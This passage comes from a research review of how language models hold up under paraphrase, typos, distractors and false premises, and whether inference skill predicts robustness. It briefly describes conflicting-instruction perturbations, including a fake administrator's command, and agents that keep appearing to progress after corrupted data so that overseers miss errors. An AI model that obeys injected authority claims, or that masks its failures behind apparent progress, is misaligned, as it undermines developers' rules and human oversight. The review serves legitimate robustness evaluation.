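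- The variance within items measures how much the answers to one item differ between versions. It is 0.25 for item 2 and 0 for the others, which averages to about 0.083. It reflects the wording.

The two parts add up to 0.25. Brittleness is the second part as a share of the total:

brittleness = variance within items ÷ total variance

In the example, brittleness is one third. The measure separates the imaginary models A and B, which had the same average robustness. Model A, which failed one rewording of every question, has a brittleness of 100%, and model B, which always failed on the same ten questions, has a brittleness of 0%.

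Brittlebench puts brittleness at roughly half for most of the downloadable models and at more than a quarter for the two commercial models. These figures are the share of variance that comes from rewording, not the share of answers that change. If the model in the table had got everything right except one version of item 3, it would be right eleven times out of twelve, yet its brittleness would be 82%, because most of the little variance left would be between versions of the same item. A very accurate model can therefore have a high brittleness score even though rewording does it little harm.

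The scores are also upper bounds on the effect of wording. Some models give different answers to the same text on different runs, and Brittlebench ran each version only once, so it can't separate out that randomness. A harsher set of edits would also raise the scores, so they can only be used to compare models tested on the same edits.

### Irrelevant clauses, in 2024 and since

Brittlebench's edits mostly preserve a question's content, but one of the best-known results on language models comes from adding irrelevant content. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues built GSM-Symbolic by turning problems from GSM8K, a standard collection of school arithmetic problems, into templates whose names and numbers could be changed. In one experiment, they added a clause that had no bearing on the answer, like the dining car in the train question. According to *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving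 and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026), accuracy fell by up to 65%, and Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as evidence that the models matched patterns instead of reasoning. School problems rarely include a number that isn't needed for the solution, so a habit of using every number would usually have worked.

In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) tested newer models on the 100 problems behind those templates, using a wider range of changes. Six types of change leave the correct answer the same: paraphrase, spelling errors, new formatting, irrelevant sentences, extra material on the same topic, and conflicting instructions. A seventh makes the problem unanswerable, so the right response is to refuse or point out what is wrong.

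Each family has five levels. For the first five, the level depends on how much of the text changed:

severity = 1 − 2M ÷ T

M is the number of matching characters in the original and new versions, and T is the total number of characters in both. If a 100-character problem gains a 100-character irrelevant sentence, M is 100 and T is 300, so the severity is about 0.33. Golsefid assigned levels by this measurement, regardless of the intended level when the program wrote the change. Conflicting instructions have their own scale, from a mild "perhaps" at level 1 to a fake administrator's command at level 5.

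A language model wrote 5,673 candidates, and 4,473 passed automatic checks. For four of the families, one check was an NLI test that required the new text to entail the original. The train question with the dining car would pass because it still contains everything in the first version. The first version doesn't mention a dining car, so it doesn't entail the new one, and requiring entailment in both directions would reject every candidate with an added sentence.

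Golsefid summarises each model by its collapse point, the lowest level at which its accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on the unaltered problems. OpenAI's o4-mini got 98% of the unaltered problems right, so its collapse point is the first level where it scores below 78.4%.

| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | none | none | none | none |
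| Spelling noise | none | none | none | level 2 |
| Formatting | none | none | none | none |
| Irrelevant sentences | none | none | level 1 | none |
| Extra material | none | none | level 3 | none |
| Conflicting instructions | level 5 | level 5 | level 2 | level 4 |

Irrelevant sentences caused a large drop only in GPT-4o mini, the oldest of the four models. On a score that gives heavily altered problems more weight, it fell from 89% to 68%, while the others stayed within about 1.5 points of their accuracy on the unaltered problems. The irrelevant clauses from 2024 were different, so comparing the two results gives only a rough measure of progress, but they suggest that an irrelevant sentence in a school problem no longer lowers most newer models' accuracy much.

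Harder distractors still lower the accuracy of small models. *DAGGER* (2026) added them to mathematics problems in Bangla, and the most harmful ones gave quantities for people or things related to those in the question. Accuracy fell by up to 40.7 points among models without reasoning training. Models with such training did better but still lost between 14.2 and 19.9 points, and they used about five times as much text to reach an answer. Bangla is much rarer than English in most training data, which may have made the distractors harder to ignore.

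### Conflicting instructions and impossible questions

All four models Golsefid tested collapsed under conflicting instructions, though the two strongest did so only at the most forceful level. Golsefid counts any departure from the original answer as a failure. That is reasonable when the added text hints at the wrong operation, because the model can tell from the problem that the hint is wrong. It is less clearly reasonable when the text claims an administrator's authority and orders the model to do something else. A model that obeys may have understood the problem but misjudged which instruction to follow, which is more like failing under an attack on developers' rules than making an error about arrival times.

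Unanswerable problems test sensitivity, since the change in the text changes the correct response. The models refused or flagged 92–95% of problems that lacked essential information and 78–90% of those that relied on fabricated evidence. When the premise was impossible, as in a problem about a train that arrives before it leaves, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini did so only 7–8% of the time, and usually did the arithmetic and returned a number. Phi-4-mini, the weakest of the four at ordinary problems, refused or flagged 47% of the problems with impossible premises.

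The instructions probably contributed to this failure, because they told every model to return a final numerical answer. But the models still objected when information was missing, even with the same instructions. The failure also explains the alarming drop in Golsefid's overall curves. The accuracy of o4-mini falls from 98% on unaltered problems to 65% at level 5, where Golsefid placed the impossible premises, but it never collapsed on the five families of ordinary changes.

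The study is small. It covers four models from 2024 and 2025, all of its problems are school arithmetic, and it averages only 120 conflicting-instruction tests per level. Golsefid, its sole author, used language models to check the altered problems and to score the replies to unanswerable ones, and left a comparison with human judgments to future work.

### Misleading input over several turns

*The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) tests newer models as scientific agents, systems in which a language model works through a problem step by step and can use tools. Lyu, Ma and colleagues turned 620 problems in biology, chemistry, physics and mathematics into conversations of 3 to 13 turns, where later turns depend on earlier results. They inserted one misleading or altered element into each conversation at a suitable turn, and ran each model three times on both the clean and the altered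 versions. The eight models include Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, both from July 2026.

The 13 types of change belong to four stages of the work. The table gives the average loss in task accuracy for each stage, in points:

| Stage | Examples of a change | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 | Average of eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the problem | "vitamin C" for "ascorbic acid"; a missing temperature | 4.34 | 11.87 | 9.43 |
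| Handling evidence | a false premise; a measurement of implausible size | 15.39 | 24.68 | 21.73 |
| Reasoning | a contradiction of an earlier result; an unsuitable method | 43.34 | 53.22 | 50.69 |
| Drawing the conclusion | a claim that a leading scientist disagrees | 29.43 | 28.03 | 31.51 |

These losses are far larger than Brittlebench's, but they don't measure the same thing. Lyu and colleagues count a task as a success only if the final answer matches the original solution and the whole process is scientifically valid, so an agent that accepted an unsupported causal claim would fail even if its final answer were right. Some changes also remove or corrupt information that the answer depends on. If the conversation leaves out a temperature needed for a calculation, asking for it is arguably the best response, but an agent that does so won't have produced the expected answer.

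The changes that only restate a fact are easier to interpret. In an experiment on timing, replacing a scientific term with an equivalent one lowered the eight models' scores by an average of about 3.4 points when the change came early in the conversation and 9.6 when it came late. Converting a quantity to other units, such as 2 mm to 2000 μm, lowered scores by about 3.7 points early and 10.9 late. Lyu and colleagues suggest that a late change leaves less opportunity to notice and correct a mistake.

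When Lyu and colleagues corrupted data or statistics, agents often carried on as before. Every model lost at least 34 points of task accuracy, but the share of turns on which it advanced the task fell by less than 4 points. Of the errors that spread beyond the turn where they first appeared, 83% were still present at the end. Someone watching such an agent would see what looked like steady progress and have little reason to step in.

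Doing well on clean tasks didn't guarantee a small loss. When a conversation contained a false premise, GPT-5.6 fell from 96.4% to 65.4%, ending below Claude Opus 5, which fell from 89.1% to 72.2%. Claude Opus 5 was also the automatic judge throughout the study. It judged answers without model names, and Lyu and colleagues accepted an answer only when both the judge and human assessors approved it, which limits any bias towards its own answers. The judge could still have marked other models too harshly, since its rejection alone was enough to fail an answer.

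### Which changes still do harm

Most recent models lose little accuracy when a question is paraphrased well or laid out differently, and the stronger ones usually ignore an irrelevant sentence in a short problem. Results for damaged spelling and spacing are less consistent. Brittlebench found losses of several points even for Opus 4.5, whereas spelling noise did not lower o4-mini's score in Golsefid's test. The difference may be in the questions, since a misspelt "apples" in a school problem is easy to recognize, but a misspelt technical term in a graduate-level science question may be essential to the answer.

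False or contradictory content does the most harm, whether it is an impossible premise, corrupted data or a faulty reasoning step. Models have to detect the error and reject it, which takes more than ignoring superficial changes to the text. None of these tests involved searching for the wording most damaging to a particular model, so an attacker who did could probably cause more harm, even with the kinds of change that seemed mostly harmless here.

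## Why might better inference make a model harder to fool?

The case for a link between inference skill and robustness rests on four premises:

1. The altered text still supports the same answer.
2. The model recovers what the altered text means.
3. The model can tell that the same answer follows from that meaning.
4. The model's output depends on that judgement and not on surface cues.

If all four conditions hold, the model's answer doesn't change. For example, the misspelt train question reads, "A trian leaves at 3:10 and the trip taks 40 minuts. When does it arive?" The errors leave both numbers intact, so the correct answer is still 3:50. A model that reads "minuts" as "minutes" has recovered the meaning. It then has to work out that 40 minutes after 3:10 is 3:50, and base its answer on that calculation.

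Things can go wrong at any of these points. If a typo turned 40 into 49, a model that answered 3:59 would be correct. A model could fail to recognize "minuts" as "minutes", or read everything properly but add wrongly. It could even add correctly and then answer 4:10 because a user had suggested it.

Inference skill here means only the ability to tell what follows from a text, so improving it helps only to the extent that the model also recovers the text's meaning and gives the answer it infers. Suppose a model recovers the meaning of 95% of misspelt questions, infers the right answer from 80% of those, and gives the answer it inferred 95% of the time. Ignoring lucky guesses, it gets 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.95, or about 72%, of the questions right. Raising the inference rate from 80% to 95% adds 13.5 percentage points. But if the misspelling is so heavy that the model recovers the meaning of only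 60% of the questions, the same improvement adds only 8.6 points.

Whether an edit preserves the answer depends on the tester. The other three conditions concern the model, and researchers have tested each of them.

### Recovering the meaning

Before a language model receives text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is often a single token, but a misspelling of it usually isn't in the vocabulary, so the tokenizer builds it from smaller pieces. "Problem" might be one token, while "porblem" might become "por", "ble" and "m". The two words look almost the same to a person, but the model receives quite different tokens.

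Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, measured how much this matters. They altered text in three ways, at a rate of one word in ten in the main experiment. Two of the edits damage words, by replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard ("expkains") or by swapping two adjacent letters ("meltde"). The third leaves the words intact and inserts fillers such as "um". The table gives the accuracy of four small downloadable models on GSM8K, the collection of school arithmetic problems:

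| Model | Clean | Mistyped keys | Swapped letters | Fillers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.5% | 70.6% | 56.9% | 84.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.4% | 72.9% | 58.6% | 80.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.8% | 51.8% | 42.0% | 70.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.7% | 27.6% | 20.1% | 37.8% |

The fillers did almost no harm, even though they made the text longer. Damaged words lowered the models' scores by 7 to 28 points on GSM8K, but by only 5 to 12 points on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about a passage. This is probably because a passage often contains enough context to make up for a damaged word, while a quantity in an arithmetic problem usually appears once. To test this, Zhu and colleagues took arithmetic problems with an irrelevant sentence added and swapped letters in either the relevant or the irrelevant part. Damage to the relevant part lowered scores by 21.0 points, compared with 2.5 points for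 the same amount of damage to the irrelevant sentence.

Some of the loss on GSM8K may come from swaps that changed the correct answer, as when swapping the digits of 48 gives 84. When a swap hit a number, 77% of previously correct answers became wrong, compared with 33% when it didn't.

Larger models were less fragile, though not immune. Llama 3.3 70B lost 13 points on GSM8K to swapped letters and only 1 to mistyped keys. In a smaller test, with 100 questions from each of four datasets, mistyped keys lowered the average accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 by 9.3 points (from 90.8% to 81.5%) without thinking and by 14.7 points (from 90.5% to 75.8%) with thinking set to high. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning amplifies the damage, perhaps because a longer chain of steps carries an early misreading further.

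The evidence for that conclusion is thin. Most of the difference comes from HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most likely continuation of a text. GPT-5.4 lost 23 points on it with thinking and 6 without. The average losses on the other three datasets were 12.0 points with thinking and 10.3 without. On one of them, PIQA, which tests common sense about physical tasks, thinking cut the loss from 16 points to 8. A larger loss can also accompany higher accuracy under attack. On GSM8K problems with swapped letters, GPT-4o got 70% right when it wrote out its reasoning and 40% when it didn't. It lost more points with reasoning only because its accuracy on the unaltered problems was much higher, at 90% instead of 42%.

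### Why broken words do harm

As a model processes a text, each token draws information from the tokens before it, and attention weights determine how much it draws from each. Zhu and colleagues found that fragments of damaged words often received a disproportionately large share of attention, leaving less for the other tokens. In one GSM8K problem, mistyped letters increased the number of tokens from 48 to 63, and the fragments received 67% of the attention in the layers examined. Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 14 on the clean version, but on the mistyped version it answered 4, a number copied from the problem.

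A single example can't establish that fragmentation causes the errors. Damaged words also make the text longer in tokens, so Zhu and colleagues compared them with neutral padding of the same length. On 500 GSM8K problems, Llama 3.1 8B got 66.2% right with the padding and 64.2% with mistyped keys, a difference of ten problems. Swapped letters fragmented the words just as much, but accuracy was 68.2%, higher than with the padding. Mistyped keys lowered accuracy by 5.2 points here and by 18.0 points in the main experiment at the same error rate, so the comparison captured little of the effect it was meant to explain.

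The causal claim therefore rests on a regression and on experiments that changed the models' internal workings. The regression covered 4,160 cases in which a model had answered the clean question correctly. An increase of one standard deviation in fragmentation nearly doubled the odds of a wrong answer, and almost tripled them after controlling for the number of added tokens. But the share of damaged words ranged from 5% to 30% across the texts, so texts with more fragments generally had more misspelt words too. The regression can't fully separate the effect of fragments inside the model from the effect of the text being harder to read.

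The internal experiments are more direct. Zhu and colleagues ran each model on a clean problem and on a version with swapped letters, then reran the swapped version with parts of the clean run restored. They restored the attention, so that each token drew on the others roughly as it had in the clean run; the content, by replacing the internal representations of the fragments with those of the original tokens; or both. The table shows the share of the lost accuracy that each restoration recovered, using 100 GSM8K problems per model. A negative figure means that the model did worse than with no restoration.

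| Model | Accuracy lost | Attention restored | Content restored | Both restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34 points | −41% | +56% | +71% |
| Mistral 7B | 24 points | −25% | +25% | +54% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22 points | −59% | −27% | +45% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14 points | −164% | +21% | −50% |

Restoring both recovered about 24 of the 34 points Llama 3.1 8B had lost. Restoring attention alone made every model worse, presumably because the model then looked in the right place in the text but found the wrong content there. In every model, the combined effect of the two repairs was better than the sum of their separate effects. Even so, Qwen3.5-9B did worse with both repairs than with neither, although its small initial loss makes its percentages unreliable. The 95% confidence interval for this result runs from −300% to +18%. The intervals for the other models are also wide, so the experiment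 supports the mechanism in three small models on one task but doesn't establish how large the effect is.

Fragmentation also isn't harmful in itself. When Zhu and colleagues imitated the misread characters in scanned documents, words fragmented even more than with swapped letters. Yet Llama 3.3 70B solved 91% of 100 GSM8K problems, compared with 95% on clean text and 79% with swapped letters. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model had seen such fragments before.

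Skill at inference may still help a model guess a damaged word from its context, but asking it to repair the text is risky. When Llama 3.1 8B corrected mistyped problems before answering them, it regained half of its lost accuracy on GSM8K. On BoolQ, the same procedure cut its accuracy from 73% to 13% because it rewrote passages that the questions depended on.

### Telling what follows

A model that has understood the text must still recognise that the answer follows from it. NLI accuracy is supposed to measure this ability, but a model can also score well by remembering whether the hypothesis is true and ignoring the premise.

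McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, found that three of the largest models of the time, Meta's LLaMA-65B, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM-540B, did this to a considerable extent. In one test pair, the premise "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails the hypothesis "George Bush is a politician from Texas". McKenna and colleagues then replaced the premise's predicate with a random one, making it "George Bush resided in Texas". The hypothesis is still true, but it no longer follows from the premise.

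They also asked each model, separately, whether the hypothesis was true, false or unknown. A model was about twice as likely to claim, wrongly, that the random premise entailed the hypothesis if it had called the hypothesis true. About 10% of the random premises did entail the hypothesis by accident, which adds noise but doesn't obviously explain why the answers would depend on what a model remembers.

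In a second experiment, McKenna and colleagues replaced the names with other common names, which is an answer-preserving perturbation. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the entailment still holds if "India" is changed to "Helsinki" and "rice" to "apples". GPT-3.5 recognised 92.3% of the true entailments with the original names, but only 55.3% with the new ones. Its "entailment" answers were right slightly more often than before, so the main change was that it gave this answer less often. The original names had made it more likely to answer "entailment", although they had no bearing on the inference.

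Scores depended heavily on whether the model's memory favored the right label. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on pairs where it did and 10.8 on pairs where it didn't. The gap was much smaller for PaLM-540B on RTE-1, an older and more varied NLI test, where its score fell only from 87.1 to 83.4. McKenna and colleagues also allow that some of the performance they couldn't explain by memory or word frequency may have been real inference.

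These models are now several generations old. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) reports a newer test that removes words a reader would normally need. The table gives each model's clean accuracy and the share of its above-chance accuracy that remained after nouns were deleted. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for instance, got 74.2% of MNLI pairs right, about 41 points above the one third expected from guessing. Without the nouns, it kept 49% of that lead and got roughly 53% right.

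| Model | MNLI, clean | Lead kept without nouns | ANLI, clean | Lead kept without nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on NLI | 87.8% | 72% | 56.1% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56% | 71.4% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49% | 57.7% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36% | 63.6% | 23% |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8% | 43% | 77.9% | 38% |

Without its nouns, a sentence rarely makes clear who did what to whom, so a model that judged only whether one sentence follows from the other would lose most of its lead. It could keep some, because the remaining words can settle some pairs, for instance when one sentence contains "not". The share a model keeps is therefore an upper limit on how much of its lead comes from memory and shortcuts (surface cues that match the right label in a dataset but don't make it right). On MNLI that limit is high, though lower for the large language models than for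 RoBERTa. On ANLI, whose items people wrote to fool models, most systems kept only about a quarter of their lead. A high ANLI score is therefore probably better evidence of inference skill than a high MNLI score.

### Having a skill and using it

A model can also have the knowledge an inference requires but answer on some other basis. The classic demonstration is HANS, a test set that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) to expose a shortcut in MNLI. In MNLI, when every word of a hypothesis also appears in the premise, the premise usually entails the hypothesis. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that fit this rule and 261 that broke it. A model could therefore do well by learning the rule, without working out what any premise implies.

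HANS contains pairs for which the rule fails:

- Premise: "The doctor was paid by the actor."
- Hypothesis: "The doctor paid the actor."

Every word of the hypothesis is in the premise, but the hypothesis reverses who paid whom, so the premise does not entail it. The rule gives the wrong label for half of the 30,000 pairs, including this one, and the right label for the other half. HANS tests three versions of the rule, which differ in how much of the premise's structure the hypothesis keeps. The table gives results for BERT after training on MNLI, on which it scored 84%. Guessing would score 50% in each column.

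| What the hypothesis repeats | Example where entailment fails | Accuracy when the rule works | Accuracy when the rule fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, in any order | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% |
| A run of consecutive words | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
| A complete clause | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

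BERT answered "entailment" almost every time. It got none of the pairs right when the hypothesis only swapped the subject and object, as in "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators". Online workers also had some trouble with the sentences, averaging 76%, while three people trained in linguistics averaged 97%. But the workers did about equally well whether or not entailment was the correct answer, so they were evidently not following the same rule as BERT.

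BERT probably had the grammatical knowledge it needed. McCoy and colleagues point to earlier research in which the same version of BERT did well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. Training on MNLI had done little to make it use that knowledge when judging entailment. After they added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to its training data, its accuracy rose to 100% on every part of HANS, to the nearest percentage point. Its MNLI accuracy rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%, so an ordinary NLI score could not have distinguished the two models.

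Some of this improvement came from a new shortcut. In one variant of the experiment, the added training data included passive sentences that didn't entail the hypothesis, but none that did. BERT then rejected every passive pair in which entailment was correct. But on a separate set of short comparisons with a different vocabulary, it improved from 28% to 73% where overlapping words were misleading, so it had also learned something more general than the templates.

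Word overlap has also affected models that reason in steps. *First Heuristic Then Rational* (2024) added irrelevant statements, or distractors, to GSM8K problems and counted how often a model mentioned them in its written reasoning. GPT-4 mentioned 21.1% of ordinary distractors and 35.5% of those that shared words with the question. It almost never mentioned distractors on a set of artificial four-step problems. Mentioning a distractor is also a milder fault than using it, so this is weaker evidence than HANS.

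### Narrow leads

For newer models, *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to separate what a model can work out from what determines its answer. In one experiment, the researchers rewrote logical-reasoning questions and presented the answer options in four different orders to Qwen3-32B, which answered without thinking first. They found 32 rewrites that turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Of these, 28 did so in only one order, and none did so in all four.

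In most of these cases, the model picked the right answer when the options were in the other orders. Reordering should not have helped if the model could not infer the right answer from the rewritten question. The failures came from the new wording combined with the position of the options, and position has nothing to do with what follows from a text.

The four premises treat a judgement as all or nothing, but a model scores each option and picks the highest. Hu and colleagues took 399 questions that Qwen3-32B had answered correctly and measured how far the right option was ahead before the wording changed. Each question had six rewrites, which overturned 8% of the answers. The size of the lead was a good predictor of which answers would change. Given one rewrite that caused an error and one that didn't, the lead alone was enough to identify the harmful one about 87% of the time. Adding two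 measures of how the rewrite altered the model's internal state raised this to about 95%, though Hu and colleagues had partly tuned those measures on the same questions.

Better inference may also help a model find stronger support for the right answer, putting that answer further ahead of the alternatives. A disturbance that would overturn a smaller lead might then leave the outcome unchanged. Such a model could be more robust without being any better at recovering damaged words or ignoring surface cues. However, a large lead isn't necessarily a sign of good inference, since a model that has memorised an answer, or relies on a shortcut that happens to work, could have one too.

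### Stable answers without understanding

Even if better inference makes a model more stable, a stable model isn't necessarily good at inference. A program that prints "3:50" whatever it receives is stable, but it does no inference. Similarly, BERT's word-overlap rule ignores word order, so it gives the same answer even when rearranging the words of a premise reverses its meaning.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) tested for this with contrast sets in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. Experts made small edits to existing test items, usually changing the correct answer. They made the edits without looking at any model's responses, so that the items wouldn't reflect the quirks of one system. One item asks about the order of events in "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut." She was picked first and the progression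 followed. Changing "once" to "before" reverses the order.

A model is consistent on a contrast set if it gets the original and all the edited versions right. The table gives results for four of the ten datasets, using models that were at or near the best of the time:

| Task | Original items | Edited items | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the tone of film reviews | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
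| Answering yes/no questions about a passage | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| Putting two events in order | 73.2% | 63.3% | 40.6% |
| Deciding which word a phrase belongs to | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% |

The drops aren't comparable across tasks, partly because the number of edits differs. Each film review has one edited version, while each yes/no question has nearly five on average, so consistency is harder to achieve on the questions. Gardner and colleagues also tested people to check whether the edited items were simply harder. People scored 94.3% on the original film reviews and 93.9% on the edited ones. On three other tasks, their scores fell by 1 to 7 points, less than the models' scores did.

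The last row of the table is the clearest case of stability without understanding. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the "with" phrase belongs to "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". The program under test, which analyses the grammar of sentences, almost always attached the phrase to the same word, even when the phrase's ending changed. It would therefore have looked very robust to any edit that didn't change the correct analysis.

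Contrast sets can expose this fault but can't rule it out, because experts can write only a few of the possible edits to each item. Testers learn the most by combining them with edits to the same items that preserve the answer. A model that relies on word overlap or a fixed preference can pass either kind of test on some items, but it can't reliably keep its answer when the meaning stays the same and change it when the meaning changes.

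## Are models with stronger inference more robust?

If inference skill makes a model harder to fool, models with more of it should lose less accuracy when someone alters their questions. A tester can check this by comparing many models to see whether skill and robustness correlate. Models also differ in their accuracy on unaltered questions, and how the tester adjusts for this can change which model looks more robust.

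Suppose model A gets 90% of questions right before an attack and 80% after it, while model B falls from 70% to 62%.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Which looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | 80% | 62% | A |
| Points lost | 10 | 8 | B |
| Performance drop rate | 11.1% | 11.4% | A, narrowly |
| Growth in errors | 10% to 20%, or 2.0 times | 30% to 38%, or 1.27 times | B |

Model A is the better choice for getting correct answers under attack, but its lead may come entirely from its higher accuracy before the attack. Model B lost fewer points, but it had fewer correct answers to lose, and it already made so many errors that eight more in every hundred hardly change the ratio. A model that guessed at random would do best on both measures that favour B, because an attack can hardly make it worse.

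### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a way round this problem. They plotted the accuracy of many ordinary image classifiers on a harder test against their accuracy on the standard one, and fitted a line. The line gives the score to expect on the harder test from a classifier with a given standard accuracy. Effective robustness is how far a model lies above or below it. For an attack on text, that would be:

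effective robustness = accuracy under attack − accuracy under attack expected from clean accuracy

They fitted the line on a scale where a rise from 90% to 95%, which halves the errors, counts as a bigger step than a rise from 50% to 60%.

Suppose ordinary models with a clean accuracy of 90% usually score 83% under a certain attack, and those with 70% usually score 58%. A is then 3 points worse than expected and B is 4 points better. If the usual scores were 76% and 64% instead, A would be 4 points better than expected and B 2 points worse. So a tester can't tell which model has the higher effective robustness from the four scores of A and B alone, and also needs results for many other models.

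Taori and colleagues fitted a line relating the accuracy of 78 standard classifiers on an older test set of photographs to their accuracy on a new set meant to reproduce it. All the classifiers were less accurate on the new photographs, and their scores on the old ones predicted their new scores almost perfectly. Better designs raised both scores but left the classifiers close to the line, so they improved on the new photographs no more than their higher accuracy on the old ones implied. Language models could behave differently, but a study that reports only accuracy under attack can't rule out the same pattern.

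High effective robustness isn't always worth having, either. Classifiers trained on deliberately altered images averaged 6.7 points above the line on a test of neighbouring video frames. But among those built on one common design, the training lowered accuracy on the same test by an average of 8.5 points, and they were above the line only because their standard accuracy had fallen too.

Most studies of language models include too few models to fit a line, so the next best check is whether a result holds on several of the measures in the table or only one.

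### Which test measures the skill?

Madaan and colleagues provide the broadest comparison of NLI scores. They tested three of Meta's Llama 3.1 models and three Mistral models on SNLI, MNLI, HANS, the third round of ANLI, and αNLI, in which a model picks the likelier explanation for two observations. Larger models scored clearly higher than smaller ones in both families, except that the two largest Llama models scored nearly the same on αNLI. No model scored above 70% on ANLI, while the best scores on some of the other sets reached 80–90%.

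These scores depend on how many worked examples the prompt contains. With none, all six models did poorly on every set except αNLI. One example raised their scores a lot, and the gains levelled off at about ten. All six were base models, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. A low NLI score for such a model may mean that it hasn't picked up the task, rather than that it can't tell what follows from a text.

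An MNLI score can also partly reflect cues in the way people wrote the test items. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used 368 new items that none of their models could have seen, some in MNLI's style and some without its usual cues. When nouns were removed, all eight large language models they tested kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items than on the others. A model that relies on a cue that survives an edit scores well both before and after it, and so looks both skilled at inference and robust. A correlation between skill and robustness could therefore come from the cue alone.

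ANLI has fewer such cues, but it tests inference and robustness at once, so anyone who used it to measure both would be correlating the test with itself. HANS poses a similar problem because Madaan and colleagues count it as an NLI benchmark, while others use it as an attack. A fair comparison needs separate tests for inference and robustness.

Selecting test items that fool a particular model also distorts how scores rise as models improve. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, every smaller version of the model scored about 33% on ANLI, no better than guessing. On ANLI's third round, the full model, given worked examples, closed almost half the gap between guessing and the best system of the day. Taori and colleagues found a similar pattern with photographs selected because one classifier had got them wrong. Classifiers weaker than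 that one scored near chance, while scores rose steeply among stronger ones. A steep rise on such a test may show only that newer models have overtaken the one the items were meant to fool.

### More capable models get more altered questions right

The broadest evidence for a link comes from *Safetywashing*, which measured general capability instead of inference skill. It tested 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks, including mathematics, common sense, medicine and general knowledge. None of the 12 is a standard NLI set. The paper combined each model's results into one capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation in results across the models. It compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each robustness test.

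| Test | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | 81.5% | 86.1% |
| AdvGLUE | 65.5% | 69.2% |
| AdvGLUE++ | 45.8% | 48.5% |
| Three tests of attacks on refusals | −28.4% to −42.8% | −9.2% to −22.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. AdvGLUE's correlation is almost the same, so it behaved much like another capability benchmark. Training compute predicted the text-robustness scores slightly better than capability did, so it is unclear whether skill, model size or quantity of data was responsible.

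The three negative correlations are uncertain. With only 26 models, chance alone would produce a correlation stronger than about 39%, in either direction, one time in twenty, and only one of the three is stronger than that. It is safer to conclude that capability didn't help models withstand attacks on refusals than that it made them more vulnerable.

The positive correlations are with accuracy under attack. A model can score higher on that measure just because it was more accurate before the attack, so these correlations don't show that more capable models lose less accuracy when attacked.

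*Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (Srivastava, Cao and Wang, 2025) reports models' scores on GSM8K and on GSM-Plus, a collection of altered GSM8K problems. Some of the alterations add steps or change the numbers, so part of any drop in score may come from harder problems. The last model in the table is pruned, meaning that engineers removed part of its network to save computation.

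| Model | GSM8K | GSM-Plus | Points lost | Drop rate | Growth in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 84.7% | 68.3% | 16.4 | 19.4% | 2.1 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 67.1% | 16.4 | 19.6% | 2.0 times |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 95.4% | 82.7% | 12.7 | 13.3% | 3.8 times |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95.1% | 83.7% | 11.5 | 12.0% | 3.3 times |
| Mistral 7B, pruned | 30.3% | 25.4% | 4.9 | 16.0% | 1.1 times |

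Srivastava and colleagues conclude that larger models are inherently more robust. Among the four unpruned models, the two larger ones lost fewer points and a smaller share of their correct answers. But their errors grew by a larger factor, from about one problem in twenty to one in six. The pruned model, by far the worst at arithmetic, lost the fewest points and had the smallest proportional growth in errors. Effective robustness can't resolve the disagreement between these measures. The four unpruned models form two tight pairs, so a line through both pairs would put every model close to its expected score, however robust the models really are.

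The two models in each pair start from nearly the same accuracy, so the choice of measure hardly matters. Srivastava and colleagues also tested how well each model handles the intermediate steps of a solution. Llama 3.1 8B scored 24.2 on that test and Qwen2.5 3B scored 11.0, yet they lost the same number of points on GSM-Plus. Qwen2.5 32B scored 55.6 and Llama 3.1 70B scored 40.6, yet the Qwen model lost slightly more. If skill at reasoning steps protected a model, the better reasoner in each pair should have lost less. However, two pairs are very little evidence, and this is a test of mathematical reasoning, not NLI.

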